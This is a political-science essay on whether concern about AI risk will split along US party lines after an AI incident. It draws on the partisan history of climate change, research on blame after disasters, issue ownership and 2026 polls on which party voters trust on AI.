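Licensing would require companies to get the government's permission before building or releasing powerful models. It resembles the regulation in the climate experiment, so solution aversion predicts that pairing a warning with it would make free-market conservatives doubt the warning. But conservatives don't reject all regulation. Rode and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 62% of Trump voters supported regulating the pollutants that cause global warming. Licensing could also put off Democrats, most of whom already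 doubted that the government could regulate AI. They would object more to the regulator than to the rule, and might stop objecting under a Democratic president.

Making AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause relies on courts instead of a new agency. Republicans have often tried to limit lawsuits against businesses, and Democrats have often defended such lawsuits. But a conservative who resents Silicon Valley may be happy to see it sued. Solution aversion would therefore predict disagreement among Republicans, depending on whether they see AI companies as businesses or as adversaries.

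Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. Chipmakers and supporters of free trade dislike them, but people who want America to stay ahead give up nothing by supporting them. Of the four remedies, this one should be the least likely to make Trump voters deny a danger. But people can support export controls without believing that AI is dangerous in American hands, so pairing them with a warning might persuade people only that Chinese AI is dangerous.

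Researchers could test these predictions cheaply by giving everyone the same account of an AI incident, varying the remedy at random, and asking how likely a worse incident is. Detecting a ten-point difference between two remedies would take about 400 Republicans for each, or 1,600 for all four, many times the number in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. Naming a Republican sponsor in half of the versions and a Democratic one in the rest would show how much of any effect came from the remedy itself, but would double the number of people needed.

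## How climate change became a party issue

Democrats and Republicans divided over COVID-19 within weeks. They took about twenty years to divide as deeply over climate change, so pollsters recorded most of the stages of that split.

In 1990, Democrats and Republicans differed little in how much they worried about the environment. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, air pollution and the loss of rainforests. She scored each person's overall worry from 0 to 18. After she adjusted for age, income and other traits, a liberal Democrat scored one point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, two points higher in 2000 and four and a half in 2010.

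Gallup has also asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) gives the answers by party up to 2016, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* adds those from March 2026.

| | 1997 | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: effects have begun | 52% | 61% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
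| Republicans: effects have begun | 48% | 49% | 42% | 41% | 28% |
| Partisan gap (D − R) | +4 | +12 | +34 | +34 | +54 |
| Partisan gap on whether humans are the main cause | not asked | +17 | +32 | +41 | +62 |

The 1997 gap is well within sampling error, and Republicans were one point ahead in the 1998 figures that Guber quotes. Between 2001 and 2008 the gap grew by about three points a year. The gap in mask-wearing during the pandemic grew by 25 points in sixteen months, about six times as fast.

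Both parties changed their views on climate change. From 1997 to 2008, Democrats became 24 points more likely to say that the effects of warming had begun, while Republicans became 6 points less likely. Between 2001 and 2008, Republicans became 13 points less likely to say that humans were causing warming, while Democrats hardly changed. Most of the literature focuses on why Republicans became skeptical, which explains only part of the gap.

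Some of the growth in the partisan gap may come from people switching parties without changing their views, as conservatives increasingly became Republicans and liberals became Democrats. This might be why Guber also found growing gaps on soil contamination and rainforests, which politicians rarely campaigned on.

*Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew survey, also from March 2026, in which 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. This 54-point gap is smaller than Gallup's, probably because Pew also lets people answer that they aren't sure or that there is no solid evidence of warming. Republicans differ by age, with 48% of those under 30 saying the federal government is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged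 50 and over.

### Countries where left and right agree

The partisan gap on climate change is unusually large in the United States. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they live and work to help limit climate change. According to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, left and right did not differ significantly in seven of them: Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The difference in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country surveyed.

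General hostility between parties doesn't seem to explain the gap between left and right on climate. Across the 14 countries with data on both, the amount of conflict people saw between parties did not correlate with the size of the gap. South Koreans saw about as much party conflict as Americans but had almost no climate gap.

These figures compare the left with the right rather than one party with another, and they concern personal sacrifice more than belief or policy. Britain's place on the list may be out of date, since the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act.

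### Democratic allies and failed bills

Republican leaders once supported international action on the environment. Ronald Reagan's administration helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that summarizes climate science. The Senate unanimously ratified the treaty protecting the ozone layer, and in 1992 it approved the United Nations climate treaty without a roll-call vote. Most environmental votes in Congress had split along party lines for decades, as Guber points out, but voters had paid little attention.

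Most of the politicians who took up climate change were Democrats. Al Gore led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said he wanted to "ride the global warming issue" because saving energy would be good policy even if the theory was wrong. A suspicious Republican could conclude that Wirth had chosen the policy first and then looked for a problem to justify it. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and the Sierra Club, a large environmental organization, endorsed them.

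In 1993 the new Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units. It was a poor fit for a climate policy because it exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit hardly any carbon dioxide. Industries asked for exemptions, and each one the administration granted encouraged others to ask. Congress passed a small gasoline tax instead, and some members who had voted for the energy tax lost their seats over it in 1994, when Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. The Senate had unanimously resolved a few months earlier not to accept such a treaty. The administration signed it anyway but never submitted it for ratification.

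These episodes gave Republicans a popular target, but they can't have done much to split the public over the science at the time. Four years after the energy tax, Republicans and Democrats were still only four points apart on whether warming had begun. They divided sooner over spending. In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, Republicans' support for more environmental spending fell steeply in the 1990s and 2000s, while Democrats' support stayed about level. So people may have divided over the policy before they divided over the facts, as solution aversion would predict. This is less certain because support for all kinds of government spending also fell in the early 1990s.

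The debate over the Kyoto treaty has the clearest link to public opinion. Guber describes research by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, who polled people before and after the debate. Overall opinion hardly changed, but there were signs that Democrats and Republicans had begun to follow the leaders they trusted.

### Industry money and organized doubt

Limits on carbon emissions threatened the main product of coal and oil companies. In 1989 energy and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes how conservative think tanks, partly funded by oil and coal companies, promoted a few scientists who rejected the mainstream view. After 1994 Republican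 leaders in Congress gave these scientists a platform at hearings. Journalists who wanted to present both sides then quoted them far more often than their standing in the field justified.

Nobody seriously disputes that this campaign existed. The recent review *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) calls it well funded, and another review, *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, traces its origins to the middle of the twentieth century. Scholars disagree about whether it reached ordinary voters.

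Political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think that news coverage of climate denial mostly didn't cause the partisan divide. *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay about their research, reports that people and groups who deny climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, and most of those came around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. Coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% of the total in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. The partisan gap grew most after 2001, when this kind of coverage was becoming rarer.

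Counting appearances may understate the effect. George Marshall, replying to the essay in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, argued that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who can't speak without caveats. The campaign also did not need to reach voters directly. Merkley and Stecula concede that it may have had an important influence on Republican politicians. If industry money changed what those politicians said and their supporters followed them, the companies still helped cause the divide.

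A second wave came in 2009. Dunlap and colleagues describe how groups funded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, among others, turned the anger of the conservative Tea Party movement against climate legislation that year. The share of Republicans who said the news exaggerated global warming rose from 59% in 2008 to 72% in 2010.

### Democratic voices in the news

Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans were reacting against Democrats. Cues from a party's elites can repel the other party's supporters as well as attract its own, and most of the cues in climate news came from Democrats. At times Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of climate stories, and at least 90% of their messages endorsed the science or action on emissions. Republican politicians appeared less and less after 2001 and sent mixed messages. While George W. Bush was president, fewer than a fifth of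 their messages cast doubt on the science. In 2007, the year after Gore released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, he featured in more than half of Fox News's climate stories.

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) compared a measure of climate skepticism, built from nearly 200 polls, with the content of news coverage in each quarter from 2001 to 2014. Skepticism among Republicans rose after coverage included more cues from Democrats. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science expressed more doubt about it.

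The experiment shows that the effect can happen. The historical comparison is less convincing, because Democrats talk most about climate when they are trying to pass something, which is also when industry spends most and Republican politicians object most loudly. Gallup's figures don't show an immediate reaction against Gore, either. Between March 2006 and March 2007, the share of Republicans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 19% to 24%, though the share who said the news exaggerated it also rose slightly. The big drop came later, when the share who said its effects had begun fell from 42% in 2008 to 29% in 2010. Those years included a deep recession, the first two years of Barack Obama's presidency, the rise of the Tea Party and a fight in Congress over a bill to limit emissions, and annual polls can't show how much each contributed.

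Other evidence makes it likely that political messages of some kind were responsible. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, following the news should not have mattered more for one than for the other. Dunlap and colleagues also found that, between 2009 and 2016, the partisan gap on whether warming had begun was 29 points among people without a college degree and 45 among graduates. Zaller's model predicts a wider gap among more educated people when leaders disagree.

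### Was the split avoidable?

Jeffrey Heninger studied this history in 2024 for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and wrote for readers in AI safety. He concluded that a cause that begins with support from both parties doesn't have to lose one of them. Environmentalism divides Americans more than most issues do, and more than it divides people in other rich countries, but it hardly divided Americans in the 1980s. Republicans already believed in small government then, so that belief can't by itself explain why they turned against environmentalism a decade later.

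He concludes that the split came from decisions that particular people could have made differently. His summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, blames environmentalists and climate scientists for seeking allies among Democrats while neglecting Republicans who were still receptive. That neglect and the flawed bills of the 1990s gave fossil-fuel companies the chance to win Republicans over. There is some evidence that environmentalists could have won Republican support. Most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change until about 1996, and Newt Gingrich, who led the Republicans to victory in 1994, had once belonged to the Sierra Club.

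A critic who reviewed the report as if for an academic conference found the history useful but the conclusion overstated. Most of Heninger's evidence concerns Gore and Clinton, who were politicians, not leaders of the environmental movement. He doesn't say what the movement should have done differently or show what would have happened if it had. Environmentalists could hardly have created a Republican counterpart to Gore. He also reaches his conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, which is risky because he may have missed some.

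The critic suggested that perhaps environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had interests that no alliance could reconcile, and both were strong enough to win over a party. In that case, the conflict would have broken out in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would cost the companies serious money. This explanation fits the timing as well as Heninger's does. The 1992 treaty that the Senate approved set no binding limits on emissions. Like some of the early AI laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied, it was easy to support because it required little of anyone.

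The rival explanation also fits the comparison between countries better than one might expect. Of the seven countries with no significant gap, all but Britain import nearly all of their oil and gas, so they have no large domestic industry to defend. Heninger has good grounds for saying that nothing about climate change itself, or about conservatism, made a split of this size inevitable. His further claim, that American environmentalists could have prevented it by courting Republicans, is a plausible guess. They might have delayed the split, or kept the support of a few more Republican senators.

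### Whether a committed party helps a cause

Some advocates would not want to prevent an issue from becoming partisan. A party that adopts a cause puts it on the agenda, gives its voters a reason to care and passes laws when it wins. Heninger's critic suggested that without Gore, neither party might have done anything serious about climate change, and Gore nearly became president in 2000. According to Guber, activists must choose between a partisan strategy, which wins some voters and repels others, and a bipartisan one, which commits a movement to slow, piecemeal change.

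Heninger thinks the history of environmental policy is evidence for staying bipartisan. In 1990, more than 70% of each party wanted more spending on the environment, but total support then fell as Republican support declined. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s, and few after the issue became partisan. The Senate ratified four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s but did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

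Americans' concern about climate change has grown despite partisanship, which has confined the growth to Democrats and independents. According to Gallup, 44% of Americans now worry a great deal about it, up from 25% in 2011 and close to the record of 46% in 2020. Only 6% of Republicans worry that much, the lowest figure yet. The share of Americans who attribute climate change to human causes has barely changed, from 61% in 2001 to 64% in 2026.

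Heninger's count of major environmental laws may have fallen after 1990 because the basic ones were already in place, or because the parties were cooperating less on everything. He also took many of the laws from a 2013 list of those that the Environmental Protection Agency administers, which predates the largest climate law.

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 offered hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly in tax credits, for clean energy and electric cars. No bipartisan climate effort had come close to spending that much. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a tie in the Senate. In July 2025 Republicans passed a law that ended many of the credits early, including those for wind, solar and electric cars. It got no Democratic votes, and Vice President JD Vance broke the Senate tie. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries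 largely survived. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a wider and equally quick reversal of older climate policies in Trump's second term.

A committed party got climate advocates a law they probably would not have had otherwise, but most of it lasted less than three years. Whether such a short-lived law is worthwhile depends on the type of policy. A subsidy can do lasting good in three years because the factories and solar farms it helped build remain after it ends. A rule that works only while it is in force, such as a requirement to test AI models before release, would leave much less behind, so its advocates have more reason to seek support from both parties.

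### What carries over to an AI incident

The public divided over climate change long after politicians did, and that delay is the part of the climate story least likely to be repeated with AI. In 1992, 22% of Americans told Gallup that they did not understand global warming at all, and by 2010 only 3% did. While people were learning about the issue, advocates had most of a decade to find Republican allies before voters took sides. After a sudden AI incident, everyone would hear about it at once, and politicians who had spent years talking about AI could respond the same day. The pandemic, when the public divided within weeks, is a better guide to the timing.

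No single event settled the debate over climate change, either. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed studies of whether heat waves, floods and droughts change people's views. Some studies found small positive effects, some found small negative ones, and some found none. Nobody could prove that warming had caused a particular storm, and skeptics could cite the weather too. When heavy snow fell on Washington in February 2010, Senator James Inhofe had his grandchildren build an igloo and named it "Al Gore's new home."

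An AI incident may be more like pollution than climate change, because it would have a date, victims and a company whose system was involved. In the 2026 Gallup poll, 38% of Republicans worried a great deal about pollution of drinking water, more than six times the share who worried that much about climate change (UPI, 2026). The parties could still disagree about visible harm, since Guber found that they had moved apart on pollution as well. The harm would also be much less visible if an AI system broke into a company's computers than if it poisoned a town's water.

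The industries differ most of all. Coal and oil companies shared an interest in preventing emissions limits, and much of their business was in Republican-leaning states. AI companies are rivals that disagree about regulation, and the president has attacked one of them while others have moved closer to his party. Many safety rules would cost them money without ending their business, though a long pause would come closer to the threat that oil companies faced. An organized campaign to deny the danger would also have to contradict the heads of several AI companies, who have warned about it, whereas the heads of coal companies were not warning about coal in 1989.

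## Who gets blamed after a disaster, and which party gains the issue

After an AI incident with a specific date, victims and a known company behind it, people will quickly ask whose fault it was. Politicians of both parties can join in blaming the company, but if people blame the government, its supporters have a reason to play down the incident.

### How people decide whom to blame

Blame depends partly on whether anyone could have foreseen the disaster and who had the power to prevent it. A mayor who ignored a report about weak levees deserves more blame than one who never received it, and neither deserves much if only the federal government could repair the levees. Blame also depends on which party held office, because voters who know nothing about levees can still blame the party they dislike.

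The political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo ran an experiment on Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, to compare how officials' parties and responsibilities affect the blame they receive. Katrina suited this comparison because Republicans ran the federal government while Democrats ran Louisiana and the city. According to START, a consortium that studies terrorism, 397 American adults took the experiment's online survey in May 2006. They ranked seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage. Some respondents saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both.

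Party labels made people more likely to blame officials of the other party. People made more principled judgments when they knew the officials' jobs. The sample was small, with at most about 130 people per version if the groups were equal, so the experiment is better evidence that labels affect blame than of how large the effect is. Malhotra (2008) reported in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* that job titles moved Republicans' and Democrats' views of who was to blame in the same direction, even though the two groups disagreed in general about the proper roles of state and federal government.

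*Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* (Healy, Kuo and Malhotra, 2015) found that partisan bias in blame for the September 11 attacks was strongest toward officials whose jobs were relevant to the attacks. The researchers asked about officials whom presidents of both parties had nominated at different times, so they could truthfully attach either party's label to the same person. Clear reporting about who was in charge of an AI system, and who was supposed to inspect it, may therefore show people where to direct partisan blame, even though the earlier evidence suggests it would bring the parties' judgments closer together. By that logic, the head of a federal AI testing agency would attract more partisan blame after an accident than the secretary of agriculture would.

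Politicians also try to steer blame. Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008) found in *Shifting the Blame* that national politicians persuaded people that Louisiana's government was at fault for the response to Katrina, though the size of the effect depended on people's existing leanings. People who paid more attention to the coverage were more likely to accept this account.

### Voters reward relief more than preparedness

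A government can also escape blame by responding well. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared votes with disaster spending in American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their basic model was:

vote for the president's party = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote + county effect + year effect

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The model therefore tests whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after the government spent an unusually large amount there.

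Doubling relief spending was associated with an increase of about 0.24 percentage points in the vote share of the president's party, and a tenfold increase with about 0.8 points. The estimate for preparedness spending, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The damage itself had no significant effect on the vote either, so voters seem to have judged presidents more on what they did afterward than on how bad the disaster was.

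Preparedness spending nevertheless prevented far more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage over the following election cycle, or $7.37 for every dollar. Including later years, they put the value at about $15 per dollar. This is an average, so the next project funded might be worth less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

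Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments soon after a disaster, while the benefits of preparedness may arrive years later, under another president. Voters also can't see the flood that a levee prevented. But they may care more about preparedness than these election results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study that found more interest in preparedness than legislators usually assume. Both findings can be true if people value preparedness when someone brings it up but don't notice it when they vote.

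Requiring companies to test AI models before release is preparedness in this sense, and if it works, its success is hard to see because no accident happens. Hearings, fines and emergency orders after an accident are much more visible. A president might therefore gain more from responding forcefully to an AI incident than from preventing it, although evidence about payments to flooded counties may not apply to rules for software.

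### What it means for a party to own an issue

Blame can affect which party people trust on an issue long after the event. Issue ownership is a party's lasting reputation for handling an issue better than its rival. John Petrocik set out the theory in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), arguing that a party develops this reputation through a long record of attention to a problem, often because its core supporters care about it. Its candidates then try to focus elections on the issues it owns instead of debating the other party's strongest issues.

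Petrocik thought a party's advantage on matters such as the economy and war was more like a lease. If a recession happens under one party's president, the opposition gains the advantage and keeps it until it performs badly itself. A poll that The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026 fits this pattern. Republicans had led on the economy for most of Trump's first term and all of Joe Biden's presidency, but 37% of registered voters now preferred the Democrats' approach and 36% the Republicans'.

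Patrick Egan argued in *Partisan Priorities* (2013) that parties own issues because they make them a priority, spending money and passing laws on them when in power, and not because they get better results or hold more popular positions. He also found that parties pay less attention to public opinion on the issues they own, so ownership can lead a party toward policies most voters don't want.

Pew Research Center (2026) published figures in July that give examples of issues one party owns. On crime, 43% of adults agreed with the Republicans and 29% with the Democrats. Democrats led by 14 points on both health care and the environment. On AI, by contrast, 51% agreed with neither party.

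Parties have reason to compete for an issue that neither owns, because either can still win it. A Democrat is unlikely to overturn the Republican lead on crime with a few speeches, but half the country was still open to whichever party made a convincing case on AI. The reward was small at the time, since only 2% of voters in a July poll for Puck (2026) named AI as the country's biggest issue, but a frightening incident could make it much larger. On Petrocik's account, if voters blamed the governing party, the opposition would gain a "lease" on the issue, meaning a temporary advantage. To own the issue, the opposition would probably have to keep working on AI for years.

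Even when one party owns an issue, both parties can agree about the risk and compete over who is better at reducing it. Republicans have long had the advantage on crime, but Democrats agree that murder is bad. Climate change shows that ownership can also coexist with deep disagreement about the facts. The difference may depend on what the other party's supporters have to defend.

### How blame can lead to denial

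Suppose an AI system causes serious harm while a Republican is president, and Democrats blame his light regulation of the industry. A Republican who wants to defend him can say that nobody could have foreseen the accident, that someone else had control of the system, or that the harm was minor. Only the last defense requires playing down the danger. A Democrat has an incentive to emphasize the danger, because a worse accident makes the president look worse. If enough people on each side reason this way, the partisan gap in concern grows even though everyone has seen the same event.

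Which party is more alarmed by a crisis depends on who is president. Republicans worried less than Democrats about COVID-19 under Trump but more about Ebola under Obama (see the section on the pandemic). An AI accident under a Democratic president could therefore alarm Republicans more than Democrats.

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, said in an interview with Pethokoukis (2025), in *The political economy of AI*, that if AI caused visible harm or large job losses, Democrats could easily blame the Republican administration's light-touch approach and its close ties to technology companies. He expected very restrictive policy to follow if that became a winning message. But he warned that if Democrats went too far, they could appear to be persecuting the industry, which might make its alliance with the right permanent. He advised Republicans to make some effort to prevent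 harm, so that Democrats would have less to gain from a crackdown.

By October 2026, many voters already faulted the government. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. A third of Republicans said this about the administration, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same poll.

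These Republicans criticized their own president, which is evidence against the simple explanation that supporters deny a danger to protect their leader. But two-thirds of Republicans did not make this criticism. Some may have thought the risks were small, and others that Trump was handling them well. The question doesn't distinguish between the two groups, and only the first would be playing down the danger.

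### When a company takes the blame

If people blame a company instead of the president, his supporters can accept that the danger is real without criticizing him. The public seems ready to blame companies. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in September that nearly three in four Americans thought technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm. Democrats can attack a company's carelessness as corporate greed, and Republicans can attack it as another abuse by Silicon Valley. Some of them already had reasons to do so before the Hugging Face break-in, which has since led to lawsuits and Senate inquiries.

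Which company is at fault may matter. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling project, measured industry leaders' net favorability in early October, which is the share of people with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one.

| | Net favorability, all | Net favorability, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | −20 | +31 |
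| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | −26 | −12 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | −9 | not reported |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | −6 | not reported |

After an accident at one of Musk's companies, many Republicans would have a reason to defend him. Politicians in both parties could blame Zuckerberg with less political risk. Reactions to Altman and Amodei are harder to predict, because 65% of Americans didn't know who Altman was and 83% didn't know who Amodei was, so politicians could still shape most people's first impression of either man. Trump has already described Anthropic as a left-wing company, so after an accident there, Republicans might be eager to blame it and Democrats might make excuses for it.

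Politicians can also blame a government for what a company did by asking who allowed it. Trump had made this easier before the October polls. Navigator Research says he argued at a September meeting with technology leaders that AI companies should regulate themselves. 商傳媒 reports that several leading developers agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, but with no consequences for breaking them. If one of these companies caused a serious accident, Democrats could say that the president had been warned and had chosen to trust it, which would make the accident look both foreseeable and under his control.

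Even when both parties agree that a company is at fault, they may also disagree once Congress has to choose a remedy. Senators from both parties can support a hearing to criticize an executive, but they may disagree about whether the company's next model should require a license.

### Which party Americans trust on AI

Polls from September 2026 disagree about which party had the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll with Republicans two points ahead, within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll with the parties almost level and 39% saying neither could be trusted to do a good job. Quinnipiac University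 Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats 13 points ahead.

| Poll | Who answered | Democrats | Republicans | Named no party | Democrats' share of those who named a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Adults | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 29 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
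| Navigator Research, October 1–5 | Americans | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

Wording explains much of the difference in how many people named a party. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job and recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which 13% did. AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, and more people chose it than chose either party. Many people who slightly prefer one party will name it if they have to choose, but will say "neither" if that is offered. AP-NORC also surveyed all adults, including people who don't vote and may have weaker party preferences.

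Wording of this kind doesn't explain why Republicans led on AI in the Times/Siena poll but trailed by 13 points in the Quinnipiac poll, because most people named a party in both. If each poll interviewed about 1,000 voters, the 15-point difference in the Democratic lead is more than chance would normally produce. The polls differed much less on the economy and immigration, so Quinnipiac didn't simply reach more Democrats. Its Democratic lead was six points on the economy and three on immigration, compared with seven on each in the Times/Siena poll.

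Timing may explain some of the difference between the polls. The Times/Siena results came out just as the argument over slowing AI development became front-page news, and Rothschild noted that Trump had spent that week attacking "doomers" online. The Rasmussen and Quinnipiac results came later, so voters may have moved toward the Democrats after Trump publicly took a side. The near tie in the late-September AP-NORC poll fits this explanation less well, but so many respondents named no party that its two-point lead is a weak measure of which way they would lean.

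Navigator Research asked about trust in "Trump and Republicans," so the Democrats' nine-point lead may partly reflect opinions of Trump. Only 33% of respondents approved of his handling of AI, while 52% disapproved. But only 32% trusted Democrats more on AI, so disapproval of Trump did not always translate into trust in Democrats. On AI, 44% trusted neither party or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 26% of registered voters approved of Trump's handling of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

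Democrats therefore probably had a modest lead by early October among people willing to choose a party, but they did not own the issue. Their lead also varied by age. In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

### The Democrats' plans for 2028

Democrats who may run for president in 2028 are trying to make this lead last. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported an analysis of nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases from 21 possible candidates between January 1 and October 15. The candidates included Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Over that period, their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. Technology became the second most common subject of the releases, after jobs and the economy.

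Rishi Bharwani of Reset Tech, the nonprofit that commissioned the analysis, said that people had first seen AI as a "jump ball" between the parties and that Democrats were now gaining a real advantage. Reset Tech campaigns for technology regulation, so it benefits if politicians believe this. The count also covers technology in general, and the most common topics in the releases were data centers and banning phones in schools, which have little to do with an AI system escaping its operators' control. Democrats could become known for opposing data centers but not for preventing AI accidents.

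They also had no common plan. In September, Rothschild described them as stressing the urgency of AI without a shared policy. By late October, their proposals included disclosure requirements for AI models, "kill switches" and a House resolution against bailing out AI companies. New York had also become the first state to pass a moratorium on new data centers. Under Egan's theory, a party with such a scattered record would not yet own the issue, because it has to commit to the issue when it has the power to legislate.

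Many Republican voters are worried about AI, but their president embraces the industry. Mills and Curi report that some Republicans, such as Ron DeSantis, are distancing themselves from Trump on AI. A Republican who runs for president in 2028 on stricter AI rules would make it harder for Democrats to own the issue, and would give Republican voters a way to take the danger seriously without switching parties.

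## What partisan media add

A Republican politician who takes AI risk seriously can influence only the voters who hear the message, and most of them will hear it through a news program, a social media feed or a chatbot. Any of these can change the message or leave it out.

A partisan outlet can affect what its audience thinks of an AI incident by choosing whether to cover it. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla use the term "partisan coverage filtering" for reporting facts that help an outlet's side and omitting those that don't. An outlet can also frame an incident, for example by presenting the same break-in as a sign of danger or as an excuse for regulation. Finally, an outlet can relay a party leader's cue without adding any argument of its own. In Zaller's model, this raises the chance that a person receives the message.

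About one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, according to Poliscidata's summary of another study by Broockman and Kalla. Even if it shifted all of those viewers' opinions by ten points in the same direction, national opinion would shift by only about 1.4 points. But roughly one in four Republican primary voters watches that much Fox News, and Republican politicians who fear losing a primary have good reason to care what those voters hear.

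### What Fox News viewers did about COVID-19

People who choose to watch Fox News already differ from people who choose CNN, so simply comparing the two audiences can't show how the channels affected them. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) avoided much of this problem by comparing two opinion programs on Fox, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*. These were the most-watched cable news programs in the country, and in 2019 they covered similar topics in similar ways.

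Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity diverged sharply over the coronavirus. Carlson warned from late January 2020 that it was a serious threat and blamed China for hiding it. Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against President Trump. The main difference in February was whether they covered the virus at all, but by early March both mentioned it about equally often and differed in how they framed it. By mid-March, Hannity's coverage was as serious as Carlson's.

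In early April, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or over who watched Fox. Hannity's viewers said they had started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more, four to five days later than other Fox viewers. Carlson's viewers said they had started three to four days earlier. These people had chosen which host to watch, though, and had to remember dates from weeks before.

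To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers relied on the television schedule. In some places, more people happen to have a television on when *Hannity* airs. If Fox is also popular there, more of them end up watching him, whatever they think of the virus. The researchers therefore predicted how much more people in each area watched Hannity than Carlson from this product:

televisions on during *Hannity*, excluding those showing Fox × Fox's local audience share outside the two programs' hours

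They adjusted for each factor separately, so the estimate relied only on the combination of the two. Increasing the audience difference in Hannity's favor by one standard deviation led to an estimated 26% more COVID-19 deaths by March 28 and 38% more by April 4. A simpler comparison, which adjusted for local conditions but did not use the schedule, found only 4% more deaths by March 28. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is very uncertain. The effect on cases peaked in mid-March, as the two hosts' coverage converged, and the effect on deaths followed.

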